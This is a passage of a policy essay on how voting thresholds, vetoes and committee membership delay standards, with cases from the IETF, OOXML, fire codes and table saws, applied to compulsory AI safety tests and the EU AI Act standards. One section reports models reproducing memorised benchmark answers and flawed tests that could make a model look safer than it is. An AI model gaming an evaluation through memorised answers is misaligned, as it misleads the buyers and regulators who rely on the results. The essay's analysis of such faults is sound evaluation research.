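Such a deadlock ends only when something outside the committee changes what happens without a standard. Suppose a new law makes the developer pay an outside assessor 2 million a month until there is a standard. With committee costs, the deadlock now costs the developer 2.2 million a month. Accepting the test would cost 1.5 million a month, so it would save 0.7 million a month by settling. A serious accident or a large customer's demands could have a similar effect. But a strict fallback can also give supporters a reason to delay, if they prefer the outside assessor to the proposed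 standard.

A deadline's effect depends on what happens when it expires. The deadline in Farrell and Simcoe's model ends with a decision in favour of one proposal. ISO's 36-month limit can end with the project being cancelled, which leaves the default in place. Cancellation hurts both sides if they need a common plug, but it may give opponents of a test what they want. Shortening such a deadline could speed up a committee but make a verification requirement less likely to survive.

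Not every opponent of a test gains from delay. A company that dislikes one clause may still need the rest of the standard, and in Europe a delay can leave it without the presumption of conformity. A developer that already runs the test loses little if it becomes compulsory, and may want its rivals to bear the same expense. The argument therefore applies best to a standard that offers opponents few other benefits. It applies whether or not opponents act in good faith, because a sincere objector saves just as much money by waiting.

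### Evidence from the IETF

Researchers can measure delay at the IETF because it keeps public records of its drafts and discussions. Its first meeting in 1986 drew 21 people, while meetings in 2001 regularly drew more than 2,000, according to Simcoe (2006), in *Delay and de jure standardization*. Over roughly the same period, the internet went from a research network to a large commercial market, and the IETF's work slowed. Commercial conflict might have caused the slowdown, but so might more complicated technology or an overloaded organisation.

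Simcoe (2010, final version 2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tried to separate these explanations. The study covers drafts that 249 IETF working groups received from January 1993 to December 2003. Of these 3,521 drafts, 2,601 were revised at least once. Simcoe followed the drafts until June 2008 and measured the time from the first version of each to the last. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days.

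Simcoe measured commercial conflict with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. For each draft, he calculated the share of email domains on the working group's mailing list over the previous year that belonged to companies, mainly those ending in .com or .net. The idea is that a group with more companies on its list is probably working on something closer to the market, where the choice of design creates winners and losers. Across the IETF, the share of company domains rose by about 30 percentage points over the period.

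The most useful part of Simcoe's design is the comparison group, which consists of documents the IETF publishes to share information or describe experiments, without endorsing them as standards. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, so a slow chair or a difficult technology should delay them too. But companies have much less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Simcoe compared how publication times changed with commercial participation for standards and for these other documents, and attributed the difference to conflict.

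In the main comparison of 773 standards and 393 other documents, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard. A rise of 30 points would add about 234 days, nearly eight months. Simcoe also estimated the effect in several other ways. The ranges and 30-point totals below follow from his estimates and their standard errors.

| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Approximate 95% range | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
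|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.8 | 4.1 to 11.5 | 234 |
| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 3.1 to 10.5 | 204 |
| Only differences within the same working group | 5.4 | 1.3 to 9.5 | 162 |
| Allowing for drafts that change type during review | 12.3 | 0.7 to 23.9 | 369 |
| Standards alone, with no comparison group | 4.2 | 1.3 to 7.1 | 126 |

All five estimates show extra delay, ranging from four months to a year. The working-group comparison is reassuring because it controls for lasting differences between groups, such as how hard their subjects are. Its smaller estimate suggests that some of the eight months may reflect such differences, although the ranges overlap too much to be sure.

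Other results fit the theory. Delays grew most in areas such as applications, where companies were developing new products, and least in the older, more settled layers of the internet. Relative to the comparison group, standards with an author from a university or non-profit took about five months longer than those from companies alone. Simcoe suggests such authors have less to offer in a bargain, because they usually work on only one or two standards and cannot trade patents or favours. This result is weaker, and it is no longer statistically significant when he compares documents within the same working group.

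The study has several limits. Email addresses are an indirect sign of conflict, and a mailing list full of companies may differ from others in ways that the comparison group does not capture. A second measure, based on patents held by authors' employers, showed no clear effect in the main comparison. Drafts can also change type during review. One proposal went through 48 revisions as an intended standard before the IETF published it as an informational document. Simcoe therefore checked whether the first version of each draft used the formal wording of a standard, such as "must" in capital letters. This check gave the largest estimate in the table but also the least precise.

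The main comparison also leaves out about 40% of the drafts, mostly proposals that expired without publication. An abandoned draft may be the clearest case of successful blocking. When Simcoe included the omitted drafts in a different statistical model, commercial participation still had a significantly different effect on standards than on other documents.

The study's main limit as evidence about voting rules is that the IETF used rough consensus throughout. It can show that standards took longer under this rule when companies had more at stake, but not how much time a different rule would have saved, because the data contain no other rule to compare. It also does not identify anyone who deliberately stalled a draft, since members who disagree sincerely also take longer to reach agreement.

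### From compatibility to safety

Both the theory and the IETF evidence concern compatibility standards, which make products work together. In *Four Paths*, Farrell and Simcoe estimate that these make up about 43% of American national standards, and that much of the rest deals with safety and measuring performance. Standards bodies often use the same consensus process for both kinds, so conflict over money probably slows safety standards too. Simcoe suggests that the argument could apply to certification programmes and codes of conduct, but warns that the problem there may be poor compliance or competing standards rather than slow bargaining.

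The figure of 7.8 days per percentage point does not apply to AI safety tests, because it comes from one organisation during an unusual decade and measures disputes in which nearly everyone wanted some standard. If opponents of a safety test gain from having no rule at all, delays could be much longer. Delays could also be shorter if supporters realise that opponents gain from having no rule and drop the test early.

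The idea that delay selects for quality is the part of Farrell and Simcoe's model least likely to apply to safety tests. In the model, the firm with the better design holds out longer because it has more to gain. With a safety test, the developer most likely to fail has the most to gain from delay, so the most patient member may be the one with the least safe product. But a developer with a safe product and a sound technical objection might wait just as long, so which side outlasts the other is weak evidence of whether the test was good. Even for compatibility standards, Farrell and Simcoe caution that patience can reflect something other than quality, such as a large firm's weaker need for a common standard.

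Unlike the simple war of attrition, Simcoe's model lets members make concessions. Bargaining in the model takes too long only when members have conflicting interests and lose something by conceding. Members of a safety committee can often find concessions that they lose little by making, such as a lower pass mark, fewer tests or a longer transition period. These might end a dispute quickly, but the people who bear the remaining risk may not take part in the negotiations. In that case, a fast agreement could be worse for the public than a slow one.

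Finally, firms that go ahead alone have less influence over holdouts when the standard is a safety test. A company that adopts a new file format early can attract users and put pressure on its rivals to follow. Van Wegberg (2003) similarly argues in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* that a rival group of firms that might finish first discourages delaying tactics, though the market may end up with incompatible standards. But a developer that adopts a demanding safety test alone takes on an expense that its rivals avoid. It puts pressure on them only if customers, insurers or regulators start asking why they have not done the same.

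## What the power to block protects

Vetoes and high voting thresholds slow committees down, but they also protect members from decisions that would harm them. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, ask how much of this protection a group should want. They imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing who will win or lose under it. Requiring a larger majority reduces the harm from decisions that others make against that person's wishes, and unanimity eliminates it because anyone can refuse a harmful decision. But agreement takes more time and effort as the required majority rises. The best rule minimizes the sum of this harm and the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

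Agreement becomes much harder to reach as the voting rule approaches unanimity. When everyone must agree, no member can be replaced, so each can demand most of the benefit in return for consent. If a decision needs only half the members, the others can ignore anyone who asks too much and find a different supporter. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock call the effort of reaching a decision the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

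Buchanan and Tullock draw their curves without numbers, so this example uses invented ones to show the trade-off. Suppose the expected cost of being outvoted falls in a straight line from 16, when a decision needs almost no support, to zero, when it must be unanimous. Suppose also that the cost of reaching agreement is 1 under a simple majority, 3 when three-quarters must agree, and 9 when nine-tenths must.

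| Required majority | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of agreeing | Total | Total if agreeing costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 9 | 10.6 | 37.6 |

A three-quarters majority is the best of these rules under the original figures. But if people suffer preventable harm while the committee talks, that harm should count as part of the burden of reaching agreement. If that burden becomes four times as large, a simple majority is best.

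The right threshold also depends on the kind of decision. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away established rights, as when a zoning board changes what an owner may build. They treat fire hazards in private homes differently, because a careless owner already endangers the neighbours. A required safety test for AI fits both descriptions. A developer that can now release a model freely would lose that freedom, but for people exposed to the model, the test is closer to a fire regulation. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock count the failure to act together against such harms as a loss in itself.

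### Standards that firms ignore

An outvoted member of a standards body can often ignore the result, because the standard is voluntary. Losing a vote therefore does the member less harm, which weakens the case for a high voting threshold. But the freedom to ignore a standard also gives the majority a practical reason to compromise, since the standard does little good if the main firms refuse to use it.

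Suppose a strict test would halve the accidents caused by any product that passes it, but developers with 60% of the market refuse to adopt it. If accidents are spread evenly across the market, the test prevents 20% of them. A weaker test that prevents only 30% of a product's accidents would prevent more accidents overall if everyone adopted it. The strict test could still be the better choice if adoption by some firms led buyers or regulators to demand it from the rest.

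This argument for compromise is weaker when the standard has force under a law or contract, because firms cannot ignore it as easily. Their protection against being outvoted then matters more, for the reason Buchanan and Tullock give.

### Faults in AI tests

Objectors are sometimes right that a test is not ready. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a bug description and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by filtering 1,699 problems, each reviewed independently by three experts.

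Many faults survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests rejected correct solutions that differed in detail from the original. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

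The models had also seen some of the answers during training. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or specific wording for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

A standard that made this test compulsory with a pass mark of 85% could have rewarded the wrong products. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the set. If nobody could solve them without having seen the answers, a perfect programmer would score about 84% and fail, while a model that had memorised the answers could pass. Developers would have had a reason to leave the answers in their training data, and buyers would have trusted a misleading certificate.

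Replacing the test would not have solved the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, but in July it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the test's maintainers and got no reply. An ISO committee would at least have had to respond to the same comment if a national body had submitted it.

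Mathematics tests have had similar faults. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so its competitors could reasonably object if a standard made the test compulsory.

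We cannot infer from these error rates how many faults a safety test would have. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower. Also, a mathematics problem usually has a definite answer, while a safety tester may have to judge whether a vague reply would help someone build a weapon.

The same fault can be more dangerous in a safety test. Rejecting correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, so if a standard used such a test to show that a model could not carry out a cyberattack, the model would look safer than it is. OpenAI similarly warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

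A longer review also might not have found the faults in time. Three experts had checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and OpenAI noticed that models had seen the answers only when it tested its own newer models. A committee that spent those 18 months debating the test without running it might have learned very little. The benchmarks are good evidence that early tests contain serious faults, but weaker evidence that a veto is a good way to find them.

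### The fast-track vote on Office Open XML

The best-known ISO/IEC standard to be blocked and then revised is Office Open XML (OOXML), a document format that Microsoft developed for its Office programs. The industry association Ecma published it as a standard in December 2006, then submitted it to JTC 1, the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology, under a "fast-track" procedure. The procedure gave national bodies one month to identify conflicts with other standards and five months to vote on the finished text.

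The first vote failed in September 2007. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) records that 53% of participating members voted in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and that 26% of all national votes were negative, just over the limit of a quarter. If a simple majority of participating members had been enough, the original text would have passed.

National bodies sent about 3,500 comments with their votes. Google (2007) complained that reviewers had too little time for such a long specification and that undocumented features would prevent other companies from implementing it. Google competed with Microsoft and had a commercial interest in the result, but others could check its claims against the text.

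In February 2008, delegates met in Geneva for five days to settle the comments, which the organisers had reduced to 1,027 proposed responses. At eight hours a day, they would have had little more than two minutes for each. According to South Africa's appeal, the delegates discussed only 67 and approved most of the rest in bulk votes. The heads of ISO and IEC replied that the delegates had accepted this procedure by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions, and had discussed every issue that a national body had named as a priority. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces both the appeal and the reply.

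National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes. By the end of March, 75% of participating members were in favour and 14% of all votes were negative, according to ISO (2008). Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Their complaints included the lack of discussion in Geneva and the absence of a final text. The heads of ISO and IEC replied that the rules did not require a final text before the decision. *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* reproduces the 15 August announcement that none of the appeals had enough support to proceed. According to Cover Pages, the standard appeared in November 2008 and was 7,228 pages long.

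The failed vote led to important changes. National bodies divided the format into a "Strict" version for new documents and a "Transitional" version, which kept the features they disliked so that people could convert old files. Alex Brown, who had run the Geneva meeting, argues in *Microsoft Fails the Standards Test* (2010) that this division persuaded enough countries to approve the text.

The national bodies had won the text they wanted, but the changes had less effect on the software people used, and the bodies could not make Microsoft, the main supplier, use the new text by default. Brown complained that the pre-release version of Office 2010 still created Transitional files, and that the standard was "still lousy with defects". According to OSNews, Microsoft replied that it had not had time to support the Strict version. It later added Strict as an option, but the Library of Congress,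 in *XLSX Strict (Office Open XML), ISO 29500-1:2008-2016*, found no sign of wide use as of February 2017.

One late change also introduced a fault. The Geneva meeting approved a different way of storing dates in spreadsheets, but most of the experts there specialised in text documents. According to the Library of Congress, the published standard allowed dates in Transitional files that existing programs could not read. ISO and IEC approved a correction in December 2011, three years after publication.

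The failed vote delayed approval by about seven months and improved the text in at least one important respect. The delay was probably justified for a document format, since people could keep using Office in the meantime. A similar delay would be harder to justify for a safety test if people were being harmed while the committee revised it.

### Correcting mistakes after adoption

The case for blocking a doubtful test is weaker if the committee can correct the test quickly. Suppose a standard will last 36 months. A sound test would prevent 2 million of harm a month, while a faulty one would cost 3 million a month in wasted work and false confidence. The test has a 60% chance of being sound now, and another year of review would raise that chance to 80%.

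If nobody can correct a fault before the standard expires, the expected benefit is zero for adopting the test now and 24 million for waiting a year. If the committee can correct a fault within three months, the expected benefit is 66 million for adopting now and 45 million for waiting. The two choices are equal when a correction takes two years, and waiting is better only if it takes longer.

Epoch corrected FrontierMath about a month after announcing the errors, while the correction to OOXML's dates took three years. Given the example's figures, a committee that makes corrections as fast as Epoch should adopt the test now, and one that takes three years should wait. The delay also includes the time needed to discover a fault, and the faults in SWE-bench Verified went unreported for 18 months.

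A committee can limit the harm from a mistake by publishing a provisional specification, setting a review date, or keeping the test questions in a separate document that is easier to update. *OOXML*, an article by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that after the first vote on OOXML, New Zealand and France suggested publishing it provisionally, as a technical report, to allow more time for work on it.

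Each of these methods has a weakness. A provisional text can become permanent if nobody has to decide whether to keep it. The OOXML standard allowed for removing the Transitional features later but set no date, and Transitional remained the usual format for new files. A separate list of test questions is easier to correct, but whoever maintains it can make the test stricter or weaker without the committee's agreement. Members may therefore object to the list for the same reasons they would object to the test.

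Blocking rules can also keep a faulty test in place after adoption. If removing or correcting the test requires another vote, the members who benefit from the fault can vote against the change. A review date helps only if the test expires without a vote to renew it, or if the committee can correct it by an easier vote than the one that adopted it.

### Evidence that an objection improved a draft

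An objection has improved a test if the revised version gives fewer wrong results. Independent laboratories could check this by running the old and new versions on the same models. If the test measures whether models refuse dangerous requests, the laboratories should include some models known to refuse reliably and others whose safeguards have been removed. A better version would pass more of the reliable models and fail more of those without safeguards. A higher overall pass rate would not show improvement, because the committee might only have made the test easier to pass.

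Even a real improvement does not prove that the objector needed the power to block, because countries that vote in favour of an ISO draft can also send technical comments. Researchers could compare how often committees fix genuine faults reported by supporters and by opponents. If committees fix both equally often, the comments are enough to get faults fixed, and the negative votes add little except delay. If they fix faults reported by opponents more often, the threat of defeat probably makes them take criticism more seriously.

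Researchers could also test whether standards delayed by objections need fewer corrections after publication than similar standards that passed at the first attempt. The comparison would have to account for complexity, because complicated drafts are likely to attract more objections and contain more faults.

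## Who casts the votes

The same voting threshold can produce opposite results in two committees whose members have different interests. Suppose a 30-member committee votes on a clause that would require outside testing of AI models, and the clause needs two-thirds of the votes, or 20, to pass. Two in ten developers support the clause, and so do nine in ten of the other members. If the committee has 10 developers and 20 other members, the clause gets 2 + 18 = 20 votes and passes. If it has 20 developers and 10 others, the clause gets 4 + 9 = 13 votes and fails.

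ANSI tries to limit this effect by requiring a balance of interests. American committees sort their members into categories such as producers, users and general interest. Under ANSI's usual test, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. The first committee in the example is therefore at the limit.

A one-third cap prevents producers from passing a safety standard alone, but it nearly lets them block one. If all 10 developers oppose the clause and the other 20 members approve it, it passes with exactly two-thirds. If one of the 20 abstains, it gets 19 of 29 votes, or 65.5%, and fails. Under a 75% threshold like IEEE's, the 10 developers could defeat it even if everyone else voted in favour.

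### Companies in national delegations

Companies have no votes at ISO, CEN or CENELEC. They join a national standards body and sit on its "mirror committee", which decides how the country will comment and vote. A multinational can do this in several countries through its local subsidiaries, and its employees can also serve as experts in the working groups that write the text. Non-profits can also take part this way. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists SaferAI among the non-profits whose staff attended a November meeting of JTC 21, the European AI committee, as members of national delegations.

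Voting by country can magnify a minority's influence. In a hypothetical vote of 30 countries, each country's position is set by simple majority in a mirror committee of 12 people. Seven people in each of eight countries, or 56 out of 360, could then produce the eight negative votes needed to defeat an ISO draft. But a group with six seats on every committee would hold half of all the seats without having a majority in any country. Real mirror committees usually seek consensus, so six determined objectors might still persuade their country to abstain, which also helps to block the draft.

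ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, has companies as direct members, and larger companies hold more votes. The European Commission objected that some multinationals had more voting power there than the bodies representing whole countries. Regulation 2022/2480, a 2022 amendment to EU law, therefore reserves three decisions for national standards bodies when the Commission has requested a standard: whether to accept the request, whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. National bodies already cast the votes in CEN and CENELEC, though companies can still influence each country's position.

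Four European organisations represent groups that national delegations may neglect. ANEC speaks for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, ECOS for environmental groups and Small Business Standards (SBS) for smaller firms. They can send experts to working groups, speak in meetings and comment on drafts, but cannot vote on the result.

Organisations without a vote can still have influence. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission noted that SBS leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The leader of a working group helps decide when its experts have agreed. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors the AI work.

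According to the European Commission, average annual EU grants to these organisations are €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. The money covers their work on standards in every field, not only AI. The Commission also lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among their main difficulties. A large developer can pay for another year of meetings much more easily than ETUC can, so delay may force a test's supporters to withdraw before its opponents do.

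During the enquiry, anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country may also send comments through their national standards body without joining it. But ETUC warns that some national consultations close before the European deadline, and by that stage the working group has already decided what the draft contains.

### Two counts of the European AI committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of JTC 21's members in January 2025. It identified 143 participants. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% (about 13 people) from civil society. The group put these figures to the European Commission (2025) and asked whether it had official ones. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that it had none.

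The campaigners had to work out affiliations themselves because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. They may have missed some people. ETUC says about 200 participants from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 meeting, though the committee may also have grown since the count. Affiliation is also an imperfect guide to interests, since a consultant may work for an AI developer, a government or a consumer group.

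By contrast, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission's account of the committee's own survey. JTC 21's Inclusiveness Task Group, which SBS and ETUC had proposed and the committee set up in January 2023, sent members the questionnaire in March 2025.

Both counts could be accurate for the people they cover. The Commission gave no response rate for the survey, and uneven response rates could reverse the result. Suppose a committee has 110 members from business and 90 others, and 40% of the business members reply while 60% of the others do. The survey gets 44 replies from business and 54 from everyone else, so business appears to be a minority. The two counts may also use different categories. A self-employed consultant could choose "independent" on the questionnaire, while Corporate Europe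 Observatory grouped consultancies with companies.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because the survey results are behind a login. According to ETUC, the survey also covered nationality, gender, experience, time commitments and knowledge of the AI Act. The task group used the answers to propose ways to make the committee more inclusive. It also publishes a newsletter for people who do not take part.

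### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), she received the complaint on 16 July 2025 and opened an inquiry on 26 September. The campaigners wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho (2025) sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect its documents.

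The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest required their disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the same openness should apply while a committee is writing the text. The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It added that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

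In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho pointed out that the court had ruled only on finished standards. The court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what powers the Commission had to demand more openness and how it would handle requests for these documents.

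The Commission may be legally correct to distinguish a draft from a cited standard, but waiting until a standard is cited is too late for anyone who wants to know why a safety test disappeared. The Commission is better informed than the public, as seven of its officials have observer status in JTC 21 and five from its AI Office can log in to the committee's folders. Yet in August 2025 it told the campaigners that it held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive minutes "directly".

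The campaigners also proposed rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule but a weak objection to disclosure, because an expert can name an employer and keep the seat. The Commission's main response on disclosure was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

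On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request concerned the work of the standards organisations, but the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, and the Commission does not run CEN or CENELEC.

A change in the law could give it more control. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the plan on behalf of the advocacy group OpenForum Europe. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes the proposal's aims as faster work and more representation for smaller companies. Adding small companies could reduce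 the influence of the largest developers, but would not by itself give workers or consumers a larger share of the seats.

### Steel and plastic at a fire-safety meeting

A balanced committee offers little protection if anyone can join shortly before the vote. The best-known example is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, a 1988 US Supreme Court case. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Testing laboratories and insurers also rely on it, so products left out of the code are very hard to sell.

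In 1980, Indian Head asked the association to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. The code already allowed steel conduit. One of the association's expert panels accepted the proposal, and only a majority at the annual meeting could then reject it.

Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic. Together they recruited 230 people. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The group spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and travel.

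At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, it would have passed without them by 390 to 164, with 70% support. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to overturn the vote because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

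Indian Head then sued under antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had subverted the process, and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, which the law triples.

The trial judge set the verdict aside because American law generally protects companies that lobby for legislation, even if they do so to harm a competitor. An appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. Allied had gone beyond trying to persuade lawmakers by exercising decision-making power inside a private association whose members competed in the same market. The Court said companies could still argue for their products with evidence, but risked liability if they packed the voting body with people who shared their economic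 interest.

The judgment gives companies a reason not to buy a majority, but it came eight years after the vote. It also depended on unusually clear evidence of recruitment, and would be harder to apply to a company that sends many qualified engineers over many years. A waiting period is a simpler safeguard, and the fire association now requires people to be members for 180 days before they vote at its technical meeting.

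### Table saws that detect a finger

Allied Tube used votes to keep out a rival product, whereas most table saw manufacturers opposed a safety requirement that would have changed their own products. Around 2000, the American inventor Stephen Gass developed a saw that passes a small electrical signal through the blade. Contact with skin changes the signal and triggers a brake, which stops the blade in about five milliseconds, so the user usually gets only a small cut. The major manufacturers did not take licences, so Gass and his partners started the company SawStop. In 2003 they petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such a system on every table saw.

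The CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard if the standard would adequately reduce injuries and most manufacturers are likely to comply. The committee that writes the standard can therefore affect whether the government regulates. For saws, that committee belonged to UL, a safety-testing organisation that also writes standards. It required better blade guards and a plate behind the blade that helps keep wood from being thrown at the user, but it did not require the saw to detect a finger. New saws began to include the guards and plate around 2010.

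Manufacturers gave several reasons for stopping there. The better guards were new, and people would keep using older saws for years, so the injury figures would be slow to show any improvement. Finger detection was expensive, and SawStop held many of the patents. The concern about patents proved reasonable. When Bosch introduced a saw with its own detection system in 2015, SawStop used its patents to stop Bosch from importing it into the United States.

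In 2017, the CPSC estimated that table-saw blades caused 54,800 medically treated injuries a year. It found no clear drop in injuries after the new guards came into use, and proposed a performance test. A probe standing in for a finger would move towards the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the saw could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. The agency estimated a net benefit to society of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year, and expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price.

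In 2014, SawStop sued its competitors, alleging that they had secretly agreed in 2001 not to license its technology and had used their votes at UL to keep it out of the standard. A federal appeals court allowed the boycott claim to continue in 2015 but rejected the claims about standards. Unlike the plastic conduit, SawStop's product could still be sold, and UL had only declined to require SawStop's rivals to adopt the technology. The courts later dismissed the boycott claim because SawStop had sued too late, so they never decided whether the manufacturers had conspired.

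The CPSC issued a revised proposal in 2023, and in 2024 SawStop offered to give up an important patent if the rule took effect. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2025, 22 years after the petition. At the rate the agency estimated in 2017, blades would have injured about 1.2 million people in that time. An early rule would have prevented only some of those injuries, since old saws would have stayed in use.

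For AI, the legal difference between the two cases matters more than their similarities. If a committee excludes a developer's product, the developer may have an antitrust claim. If the committee fails to adopt a safety test, the people the test would have protected are in a much weaker position, because the committee's inaction has not excluded anyone from a market.

### Expertise, blocs and influence

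Manufacturers say they need many seats because they understand the products best. The European Commission largely agrees, and adds that companies are the main users of harmonised standards. JTC 21 provides some evidence for this view. According to ETUC, Commission representatives told the November 2025 meeting that a shortage of technical expertise was largely responsible for the committee's delays. Removing developers could make that shortage worse and produce tests that do not work.

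But technical knowledge cannot settle every question a committee faces. An engineer can estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers, but has no special authority to decide how many the public should accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the AI Act in effect delegates such political decisions to standards bodies. A committee could let developers advise on the test method and give them fewer votes on the pass mark. The drawback, again, is that developers may then refuse to adopt the standard.

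Manufacturers also point out that they compete with each other and do not vote as one. Steel and plastic producers fought over conduit, Google opposed Microsoft's document format, and Bosch built a rival to SawStop's brake. Counting them all as "industry" would hide these conflicts. Manufacturers are more likely to vote together when a clause would impose similar costs on all of them, as most saw manufacturers seem to have believed finger detection would. Requiring a safety test for AI could similarly unite the developers that don't already run it.

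Membership counts are therefore most useful for finding gaps and concentrations, such as a committee with no one from a trade union or a company with employees in six delegations. They do not show who wrote a clause, who attended regularly or whose objection changed the text. Someone who spends two days a week on drafting may have far more influence than ten members who only read the minutes, so the survey's data on time commitments might be more informative than either headcount.

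Researchers could measure influence more directly by matching each comment on a draft to the commenter's employer, then checking which comments changed the text. They would still have to account for quality, since committees may accept more of developers' comments because they are better. CEN and CENELEC, unlike the IETF, make such a study almost impossible. Their rules keep working documents internal, and under their code of conduct experts are not to reveal other participants' identities or affiliations without consent.

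## The delayed European standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, so much of what happened while JTC 21 fell behind on the standards for the EU's AI Act is not public. But negative votes by countries cannot explain why the committee missed its August 2025 deadline, because national bodies did not start voting on the first of the requested drafts until 30 October that year.

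The standards cover high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. JTC 21 has finished one, EN 18286, on quality management. The main drafts on other subjects were still in development in July 2026, when the EU postponed the legal duties they support.

### From the request to the missed deadline

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman. Parliament and the member states had not yet agreed on the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024. JTC 21 therefore worked for almost 14 months without a final law. In 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a new one based on the finished Act.

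The committee also lost a possible way to save time when the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act. The Act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while a company's management system may also cover risks to the company itself.

In February 2025, six months before the standards were due, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope and structure of the standards, and how they fitted together. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reported that CEN-CENELEC then expected to adopt the standards in 2026 instead of August 2025.

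### The October 2025 measures

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC responded on 30 September 2025 by stopping JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, ETUC reported. The freeze lasts until the committee has dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. At their 14–16 October meeting, the boards also adopted what CEN-CENELEC called an exceptional package, intended to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

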